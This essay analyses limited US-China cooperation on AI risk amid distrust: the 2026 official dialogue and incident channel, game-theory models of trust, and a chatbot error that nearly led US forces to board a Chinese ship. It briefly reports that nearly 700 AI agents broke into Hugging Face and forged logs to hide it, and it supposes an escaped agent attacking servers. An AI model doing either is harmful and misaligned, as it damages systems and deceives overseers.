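# Limited US-China cooperation on AI risk without strategic trust

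## How the United States and China came to talk about AI risk

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its main rival in the field. They also share dangers from the technology that neither can stop at its own border, cyberattacks by AI systems among them. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), which appeared on 2 March, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, asked how much the two governments could do about such dangers together while trusting each other very little. Xiao's answer was that they could do something, provided the agenda stayed small. "Strategic mutual trust", roughly the confidence that a rival will hold back even when it could gain by not doing so, struck Xiao as unrealistic under present conditions. Limited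 technical cooperation looked more feasible, on matters low in political sensitivity and high in public importance. Xiao named five:

1. exchanges of information about failures and accidents of AI systems;
2. baseline safety principles for high-risk uses of AI, that is, minimum rules of conduct that both governments state and each applies for itself;
3. technical discussions on misuse, meaning deliberate harmful use of a model by a person or group, as opposed to a fault in the model;
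4. communication channels for times of crisis;
5. risk notification through international bodies, where one government tells others, under agreed rules, that a specified kind of event has happened.

Xiao listed these items in a single sentence, without the explanations added here. Xiao introduced the list with "might include" and did not specify who would tell whom what, or how fast. Xiao was more definite about the purpose, which was "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation". A miscalculation here is a harmful decision based on a wrong belief about what the other side did, intends or will do. In a second piece on 12 May, summarised in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao gave the example of one country's AI system malfunctioning and the other country mistaking the malfunction for an attack.

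When the March essay came out, the two governments had not formally discussed AI risk for almost two years. By the end of September they had set up an official dialogue and agreed to build a direct line for AI incidents, which are events where an AI system's behaviour, failure or use causes harm.

### The technology and the kinds of talks

Much of the official worry concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Newer models keep surpassing them, so a list of dangerous models would go out of date within months. Of these models, Claude Mythos, from the US company Anthropic, mattered most for the diplomacy of 2026 because it was skilled at finding weaknesses in software.

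An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, for example by running code or using websites. Chen (2026) reported in the Reuters article *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on models from the US company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a US firm that hosts AI models, and forged logs to cover their tracks. If the target had been a Chinese company, its owners would have seen a break-in by US software and had to guess whether anyone had ordered it.

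Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can download, run and alter them. These parameters are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Developers have little control over a model after publishing it this way, and users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that almost all Chinese models are open-weight, and that Beijing relies on this to spread them at home and abroad. The US government's AI plan of July 2025 also encourages open models, so it would be awkward for Washington to demand that China stop publishing them.

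US chip export controls limit which AI processors companies may sell to China, and under what licence. In November 2026, the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence was the H200, the second tier of the US chipmaker Nvidia's range, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to tighten the limits again and extend them to data centres outside China where Chinese firms rent computing power.

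Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks include only officials, Track 2 talks include only outside experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both. The United States and China have all three kinds of talks on AI, and they inform each other. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track 2 dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts about American proposals before the official talks of September 2026, one of Chen's sources said. In late August, a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing discussed limits on AI, according to Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, who took part. Only Track 1 talks can commit a government to anything, and their record on AI is short.

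### Geneva, and two years without talks

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in San Francisco in November 2023, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In statements issued afterwards and quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the US side called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese side called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The meeting produced no joint statement and no joint project. The US side complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, including the chip controls.

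MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the dialogue's meagre results to a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. This is probably right about who was in charge, but it may understate the Chinese delegation's expertise. Geopolitechs reports that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, with support from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. If so, China had people present who knew the subject, but they were not in charge. The officials who were in charge had a different aim from the Americans, which sending more engineers would not have changed. On Geopolitechs' reading,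 China saw the dialogue as another way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel about AI risk.

One result followed in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that had co-led it survived Donald Trump's return to the White House. For more than a year afterward, the two governments' discussions of AI were mostly about chips.

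Several Chinese experts called for official talks to resume before there was any sign that they would. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of Track 1, and at the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, both according to AI Safety in China. Xiao made a similar appeal in the March essay. It would be hard to show that any of these appeals influenced Washington. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, Washington moved because of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April that Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and would not be released to the public. Anthropic gave a group of organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences. None was Chinese, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank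 that asked for access.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, said that the two presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and the American side had commented only in television interviews. The two governments had not visibly agreed on what they would discuss. Bessent described a fairly narrow aim, a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump sounded less sure when Fox News asked him about common guardrails. He said there might be some, but that it was "a little hard" to put them on "when we are competing with each other", as Geopolitechs quotes the interview.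 Guo had spoken in general terms of promoting the development of AI and improving its governance.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen to happen. The date was still unsettled in early September, when Reuters' sources pointed to the middle of the month and a Treasury spokesperson said the two sides "may meet in October". Chen's sources gave an early account of the agenda. They said the United States wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks by AI, and had floated the idea that American and Chinese laboratories should police themselves and share information to prevent such attacks. It also wanted to raise distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which US officials accuse Chinese firms of doing without permission. The Chinese side had stressed the importance of the talks in preparatory meetings and saw them as a major result for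 the coming summit.

The meeting took place in New York on Sunday 20 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent led the American one, which included US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The meeting was a trade negotiation that also covered AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in its headline but covers it only in the last sentence, which reports that the teams also discussed AI-related issues. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that Bessent used the weekend's meetings to work on a channel for incidents.

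He Lifeng and Bessent have remained the leads. This solves part of the Geneva problem, since the two are regular counterparts and both have the authority to settle things. It doesn't solve the rest, because both are economic officials and Xinhua mentioned no AI specialists on either team. The arrangement also makes the same people responsible for AI risk and the dispute over chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, states that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the Commerce Department's November rule on chips and remote access.

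The commitments that still stand date from Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own list of results. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed AI seventh of eight. The ministry wrote that the two sides would set up an AI dialogue to compare views on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026, and that they "also agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has nearly the same wording on AI, which is reproduced in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

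The two texts differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese ministry promised it "in" November. The American text also avoids "AI" here, referring instead to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake and has made "super intelligence" the administration's name for all AI. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list doesn't mention any such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. An American official who talks about SI therefore usually means ordinary AI, not a future machine that outperforms every human, which is what researchers have long meant by "superintelligence".

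On paper, the September texts cover much of the first and fourth of Xiao's five matters, which are information about incidents and a line for emergencies. Neither list names misuse, which was Bessent's theme in May, or notification through international bodies. The overlap does not prove that officials worked from Xiao's essay, because AI Safety in China lists other Chinese scholars who were proposing incident reporting and crisis communication in May. The two lists also did not explain how the channel would work. Berkowitz pointed out at the time that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

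### Shenzhen and the round reported for 27 November

On 10 November Bessent, who leads the American side, told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to Xiao's stated aim. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which goes beyond anything in the September texts.

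Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). It was their third meeting of the year. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The day after the meeting, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written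 statement from the talks included this understanding. Neither leader announced that the incident channel was working.

For the exchange due in November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN, said the two sides had confirmed a round for 27 November. They were preparing it within their trade consultations and discussing the agenda and participants online and in person. The report counts the September talks in New York as the first dialogue and names He Lifeng and Bessent as the leads. On 24 November, the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month, in a picture caption to Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What Should the US-China AI Dialogue Discuss Next?", 2026).

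As of early December 2026, there is no known government statement or press report that the delegations met for a 27 November round, so it is unclear whether the round took place. Either a delay or a quiet meeting would fit the earlier pattern. The May timetable slipped by months, and when the two teams met in September, Xinhua gave the AI part one sentence. A session within the trade talks might get little public mention. But if a round devoted to AI took place and neither side found anything to announce, that would be a poor sign for the dialogue.

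The next scheduled occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*. The article, published on 4 December, does not mention an AI session at the summit. It covers a speech the day before by Qiu Wenxing, a minister at the Chinese embassy in Washington, who wanted 2027 to be a "year of implementation" and named four priorities for the relationship: diplomacy between the leaders, trade and law enforcement, Taiwan and other core interests, and coordination on global governance. AI could fall under global governance, but he did not list it by name.

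## What strategic trust is, and how rivals cooperate without it

Xiao's proposal depends on the difference between trusting a rival and cooperating with one. Strategic trust means expecting a rival to show restraint even when it could gain by not doing so. If the rival has nothing to gain by misbehaving, a government can expect good behaviour without trusting it.

Political scientists use "trust" in more than one sense. In one, trust is the probability that a state assigns to another state being benign, meaning that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, as a hostile state would. Kydd (2000) treated trust as a probability in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, which asked how states that mistrust each other could offer reassurance. Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out the model in detail in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*.

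The political theorist Russell Hardin defined trust more loosely in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as "encapsulated interest". In his account, A trusts B when A thinks B has its own reason to look after A's interests, usually because B wants the relationship to continue. By that definition, the United States and China already trust each other on any matter where each thinks the other wants their dealings to continue, but by the stricter definition above they don't, since neither expects the other to show restraint once that interest ends. Some of the disagreement about whether cooperation needs trust probably comes from people using the word in these two ways.

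### Predictability, verification and self-interest

A government can accurately predict what a rival will do without trusting it at all. Washington expects Chinese spies to keep trying to enter American networks, and Beijing expects the same of American spies. Both are probably right. Predicting a rival's bad behaviour accurately still helps a good deal in preventing miscalculation.

Verification means checking what the other side does, and governments mostly want it where trust is missing. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) defines trust as reduced checking. In its models, players monitor a partner less once they have seen enough cooperation. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that inspection can help where each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. It relieves immediate worries and gives some warning of trouble, although even perfect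 inspection can't guarantee that a state won't turn aggressive later. AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Xiao describes it as so complex, opaque and fast-moving that a rival's intentions are difficult to verify.

Rivals can also rely on each other's self-interest. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke called trust unrealistic in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* and argued for visibility, so that each side can see what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about it. She quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who expects self-interest to drive each side's decisions on safety. A self-interested rival keeps an agreement for as long as the agreement serves its interests, so the government relying on it has to keep checking whether it still does.

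### The security dilemma

Self-interest is not always enough to make two governments cooperate, even when both want to avoid a disaster. One of the main reasons they may fail is the security dilemma, which John Herz named in a 1950 article in *World Politics*. States that fear attack build up their power to be safe, which makes other states feel less safe and build up in turn. Jervis gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but any fleet that large could also threaten other countries' coasts, trade and colonies.

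Xiao cites Herz for the point that countries that stop cooperating out of fear often make everyone less secure. This is a loose version of Herz, who was writing about the pursuit of power. Jervis comes closer to Xiao's point with the stag hunt, which he takes from Rousseau. If every hunter stays at his post, they catch the stag and all eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. All of them prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go for the rabbit, and if he voices his doubts, he gives them a reason to do the same. Cooperation is harder in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates.

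Jervis lists several changes that make cooperation more likely: larger joint gains, greater harm from deadlock, smaller gains from cheating, less harm from being cheated, and a stronger expectation on each side that the other will cooperate. Trust directly affects only the last of these, so governments that can't build trust can still work on the others. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. In a stag hunt, a hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat that day is likely to chase a rabbit even if he trusts his companions a great deal, while a well-fed hunter can wait to see what the others do.

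### How much trust is enough

Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to tell the other about serious failures of their AI systems. In this example, with invented numbers, each gets a payoff of 4 if both report. A government that stays silent gets 3 whatever the other does. A government that reports while the other stays silent gets S, which is lower than 3 if its reports reveal weaknesses and it gets nothing in return.

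Let p be the chance that the other side reports. Reporting then pays 4p + S(1 − p) on average, and staying out pays 3. Reporting is worthwhile if

p ≥ (3 − S) / (4 − S).

| Payoff from cooperating alone (S) | Chance of cooperation needed from the other side |
|---|---|
| −6 | 90% |
| 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 0% |

If the reports contain technical details that a rival could use, S might be 0, and a government would have to be 75% confident that the other side will report too. If the reports are limited to the fact that an accident has happened and that nobody ordered it, they expose less, so S might be 2 and the government would have to be only 50% confident.

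How confident a government must be in the other side before it cooperates depends on the possible loss relative to the possible gain. At S = 0 it risks losing 3 to gain 1, and at S = 2 it risks losing 1 to gain 1. Making a deal smaller doesn't help by itself. If all the payoffs at S = 0 are divided by ten, the required confidence is still 75%, because the gain shrinks along with the loss. This matters for Xiao's agenda, whose main selling point is that it is limited. A narrow subject makes cooperation easier only if it reduces the possible loss by a larger proportion than the possible gain.

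The example assumes that staying out is worth 3 whatever the other side does. But if a government could get 5 by reading its rival's reports and sending none, it would stay out even if it were certain that the rival would report, and raising S from 0 to 2 would make no difference. The example also treats p as fixed, although the other government is making the same calculation and its choice depends on what it expects the first to do. It counts only what each side gets for itself, whereas Xiao says that both governments first ask whether any proposal gives the other side an advantage. It assumes that officials know S, although it is hard to judge how far an issue exposes a state to loss. The two governments also choose only once, with no chance to learn or retaliate.

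### Locks, overflights and parallel promises

No higher authority enforces agreements between states. According to Kydd's *International Relations Theory*, states can therefore count on each other only for what they "want to do anyway" or for what they can enforce by threatening punishment.

The bottom row of the table, where S reaches 3, describes something a state would want to do anyway. The state loses nothing by acting alone, so it needs no confidence in the other side. The usual historical example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. A Soviet warhead that a rogue officer couldn't fire made Americans safer, whether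 or not Moscow gave anything in return. The early locks, the first of which used a three-digit combination, were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. Soviet engineers could judge a basic design for themselves and build their own locks, so they didn't need to trust the Americans much either.

According to another account, the United States first approached the Soviets only in 1971, and the Soviets, who relied on people watching other people, weren't interested. If so, the case is good evidence that a government will offer safety technology to an enemy, but not that the enemy will use it.

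It is also unclear how often an offer like this is possible. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that American officials decided against sharing the locks with Pakistan, partly because they feared that Pakistan would then feel able to keep its weapons at higher readiness. AI raises a similar worry. Developers make models safer through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, but the same method can also train a model to follow a government's ideology. RAND therefore considers risk management and incident reporting safer subjects for talks with China than technical methods.

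When acting alone would put them at a disadvantage, governments can rely on reciprocity. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the best-known case for it in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. The winner was one of the simplest, "tit for tat", which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move, without any assessment of that player's character. Cooperation could last because the players were likely to meet again and the later rounds mattered enough to the outcome. Jervis similarly argues that splitting one large transaction into many small ones lets each side see whether the other has kept its word before going further, and limits the damage from a single betrayal. Small deals can therefore help, provided that they are part of a series.

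As Bucknall and colleagues describe, the Open Skies Treaty allowed members, including the United States and Russia, to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft with agreed sensors over each other's territory, and the host country could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. No country could claim more flights than it was willing to receive. When Russia restricted flights over its Kaliningrad region, the United States restricted Russian flights over American territory in response. Flights continued for some years, but the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

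Reciprocity has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, each side has to see what the other did. A refused overflight is obvious, but an accident that a government keeps quiet may never come to light. Second, each side has to interpret what it sees correctly. If two players are using tit for tat and one mistakes a cooperative move for a hostile one, they can keep taking turns punishing each other for a long time. An AI malfunction that looks like an attack could start the same cycle of retaliation.

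Parallel statements avoid both problems because they involve no exchange. Bucknall and colleagues call this coordination, in which governments acknowledge a shared view or pursue a common goal independently, as distinct from collaboration, in which they work jointly. In June 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that the United States and China would stop targeting nuclear weapons at each other. Neither side could check that the other had done so, and either could have changed the targets back quickly. The 2024 affirmation of human control over nuclear use is a similar statement. Making such a promise requires almost no trust because the government gives up very little, but for the same reason its rival learns little from it.

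Low-stakes cooperation reveals little about whether a rival can be trusted. Kydd showed that states can reassure each other if the trustworthy ones are more willing than the untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. In the version that Yoder and Haynes tested, two players meet twice, first over something minor and then over something important. If the stakes of the first meeting are too low, a hostile player also cooperates so that it can cheat later, when more is at stake. If they are too high, a benign player doesn't dare to cooperate. Players can therefore learn whether the other is hostile only when the first stakes are in between. Xiao's March essay focuses on matters of low political sensitivity, so the cooperation it proposes is near the low end of this range. That is consistent with the essay's stated aim, but cooperation on the five matters is likely to build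 trust only slowly.

### Does China want trust first?

Xiao adds a cultural argument. Western governments, Xiao writes, often see trust in security matters as something that rules, mechanisms and transparency can gradually build. Chinese diplomats more commonly see it as a precondition for cooperation, so they may see formal cooperation on a sensitive technology as too risky when distrust is deep. If this is right, it is a serious problem for Xiao's own proposal, because Beijing would want trust first and that trust is missing. Xiao answers that AI is "quietly reshaping this logic" because its dangers spread quickly across borders. The essay gives no cases on either side.

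Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the United States and China began cooperating on science after the political opening of the early 1970s, and that work on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and security soon followed. The opening came after two decades of hostility, so there can't have been much trust at first. But China had a reason to take part, because it was a latecomer in all these areas and, in Hecker's words, "eager to learn". In 2011 the two governments agreed to build a joint centre for nuclear security near Beijing. Between 2014 and 2020, Stanford University ran a programme with Chinese nuclear experts on dangers such as nuclear and radiological terrorism. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, say the programme built on long relationships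 between scientists of the two countries. In that case, further cooperation grew out of earlier contact, which is the pattern Xiao calls Western.

The later record supports Xiao's view more. The joint centre opened in 2016, but NTI (2026), a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts still meet there, most recently on 28 and 29 July 2026. In July 2024 China suspended official talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing seems to require a tolerable political atmosphere before it will talk, and to stop talking when it wants to show displeasure.

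But that isn't the same as requiring trust, and Washington has done similar things. Exchanges between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid American accusations of Chinese espionage. The nuclear locks are another example. RAND says that circumstances tended to favour sharing them with China too, but that a lack of earlier contact hindered it.

The 2026 agreements are the hardest to reconcile with Xiao's generalisation. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (3 September 2026), Xiao describes a worsening relationship. Bessent had floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry had accused Washington of AI hegemonism. China still agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel later that month. On this record, Chinese governments cooperate under distrust when they expect to benefit. The evidence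 is biased towards cooperation, though, because proposals that Beijing quietly turned down, unlike agreements, often leave no public trace.

### Whether some minimum of trust is still necessary

The main objection to cooperation without trust is that it may be impossible. Even a simple message is useless if the government receiving it believes nothing its rival says. Xiao comes close to conceding this in the September essay, which says that progress in official talks probably depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence" and suggests that governments could help by not announcing new sanctions just before a meeting and by toning down talk of rivalry. Xiao goes further in *Beyond the AI Race*, an undated paper that calls trust "essential for stability" and recommends small practical steps to rebuild a minimal level of it, though it also asks for a willingness to engage without trust. This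 emphasis on trust is hard to reconcile fully with the March essay, in which building trust wasn't the purpose.

The threshold calculation and laboratory evidence both partly support the objection. Unless a government would lose nothing by cooperating alone, it needs some confidence that the other side will do its part, and even the 50% confidence required in the milder example may be more than Washington or Beijing has. In Kydd's model, players can overcome any initial distrust by starting with small enough stakes. When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in an economics laboratory, intermediate stakes did help, but low initial trust still made cooperation between benign players substantially less common. The effect may differ in size for governments, which have more time, more advice and more to lose than laboratory subjects.

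However, the objection calls only for confidence about one act on one occasion, which is much narrower than strategic trust. A government can have that confidence while expecting the worst of its rival in everything else. Suppose Beijing told Washington that an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory had escaped and was attacking American servers. American officials could take this seriously without thinking well of Beijing, as long as they thought it had little to gain by inventing such an embarrassing admission. A message that an attack was an accident is harder to believe, because a government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to send the same message.

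## Miscalculation, and what a warning can do about it

Xiao's stated purpose is to make miscalculation less likely. A miscalculation requires both a wrong belief about the rival and a harmful decision based on that belief.

Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory shuts down the computers of a Chinese port. If nobody ordered the shutdown, it is an accident. The accident leads to a miscalculation if Beijing concludes that Washington attacked the port and retaliates. If Washington did order the shutdown, knowing roughly how Beijing would respond, that is deliberate escalation. Beijing's retaliation might then be unwise, but better information about the shutdown wouldn't have prevented it, because Beijing would already have understood that Washington's intent was hostile.

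The opposite mistake is also possible. If Washington ordered the attack but Beijing believed a story that an escaped agent was responsible, Beijing might leave its other ports undefended. A warning system that only ever calmed people down would cause more miscalculations of this kind.

### How AI can cause a miscalculation

The danger Xiao stresses most is that one government will mistake a malfunction for an attack. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Xiao argues that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a technical fault from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. An ordinary break-in is good evidence of intent because somebody had to plan it, but an AI agent can plan and carry out a break-in that nobody wanted,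 as happened at Hugging Face. This also makes it more plausible for real attackers to claim that a deliberate break-in was an accident.

AI can also mislead the people who use it. An analyst who asks an AI system about a rival's activities may believe a false answer, even if the rival has done nothing. Qi Haotian, writing in the same collection, worries that leaders in a tense moment may rely too much on AI advice when the system is biased, its data are flawed or someone has tampered with it. Qi adds that the problem goes beyond who makes the final decision, since militaries embed AI at many points in the chain of people and machines that leads to it.

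Misjudging a rival's progress is a slower kind of miscalculation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI-driven technological revolution could leave states unsure of the balance of power and afraid of being overtaken, which analysts since Thucydides have seen as a cause of war. Much of the evidence about a rival's progress is inside laboratories, and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) concludes that people with only public information are likely to have a limited or flawed picture. In the games it studied, one of the most common moves was to steal a model's parameters or algorithmic secrets.

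The atomic bomb is the usual historical example of miscalculation. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to look into nuclear weapons, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a race chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress but built up risk for the player, and falling behind pushed people towards them. If governments behave similarly, one that wrongly believes it is behind may give up safety unnecessarily.

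### The cargo ship

The clearest known case of a false AI output nearly causing a clash between the two countries became public on 18 September 2026. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

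Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had provided on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent the report out. Military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable.

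Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* says four sources told CNN that the military acted on the false report and moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely, discovered that it came from a chatbot and found the error. They called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

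CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN also did not specify where the ship was bound. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?") states that in the false report the parts were going to Iran, and credits a senior analyst with stopping the operation. These details are doubtful because the other accounts of CNN's story don't include them, and because Huxiu is inconsistent about the date, giving September 2025 in its summary and spring 2026 in its text.

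The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed not to know about the matter, according to Huxiu. The account therefore depends on anonymous sources, although four of them agree on the central point. The remark that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source. A boarding would have caused a serious dispute, but nobody can know whether China would have responded with force.

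A similar dispute took place in 1993. American intelligence indicated that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, but Washington did not accept the denial, and American forces tracked the ship until inspectors searched it in the Saudi port of Dammam. The inspectors found no such chemicals. Intelligence agencies can make this kind of error without AI, but a chatbot makes it quicker to produce, and in the 2026 case AI also made the mistake look professional.

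A hotline for AI incidents would not have caught the 2026 error. Somebody has to know that an incident has occurred before they can use a hotline, and the officials planning the boarding thought they had ordinary intelligence until an internal check found the error. If they had called Beijing to ask about the cargo, Chinese officials would have denied that it included nuclear parts whether or not it did. US officials would probably have disbelieved them, as they disbelieved China's accurate denial about the *Yinhe*'s cargo in 1993. The internal check stopped the boarding, but only after preparations were far advanced.

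The case also casts doubt on the idea that keeping humans in charge prevents disasters. People made every decision. One person asked the question, believed the answer and circulated the report, and others prepared the boarding. The presidents' reported understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions would not obviously have changed anything.

Better checking probably would have caught the false report. In Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, which summarises CNN's report, US officials say that different parts of the government use different AI tools and safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying the output. Several sources thought that younger analysts trusted AI too readily, and some officials thought it put analysts under pressure to work faster. Washington could require analysts to mark AI-generated findings and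 have someone trace them back to the original evidence before a commander acts on them. This would benefit the US even if China did nothing.

If the boarding had gone ahead, a direct line could have helped afterwards. Washington could have told Beijing that it had acted on a false report and was withdrawing its forces, though Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe this.

Huxiu also suggests that the case led to the incident channel, noting that the New York talks took place two days after CNN's story. It concedes that neither government has connected the two. The timing is weak evidence, because the governments had been preparing the AI talks for months. But American officials would have known about the near miss since the spring, so it may have influenced them before the public heard of it.

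### What a notice does to suspicion

A notice can help when one government has suffered an intrusion and has to guess whether the other ordered it. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much it can help.

Suppose a state has discovered a break-in by a foreign AI agent and puts the chance that it was deliberate at 30%. Governments responsible for genuine accidents send a notice 80% of the time. Attackers pretend that they have had an accident, and send a notice, 20% of the time. Among 100 such break-ins, 30 are attacks and 70 are accidents. The attackers send 6 notices and the governments that had accidents send 56. Only 6 of the 62 notices come from attackers, so

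P(attack | notice) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 10%.

In the other 38 cases no notice arrives. Of these, 24 are attacks and 14 are accidents, so

P(attack | silence) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

If attackers also send notices 80% of the time, the figure stays at 30% whether or not a notice arrives, so the notice is worthless. A notice's value depends on how much more often notices follow accidents than attacks, and a ratio of four to one is enough to make it useful.

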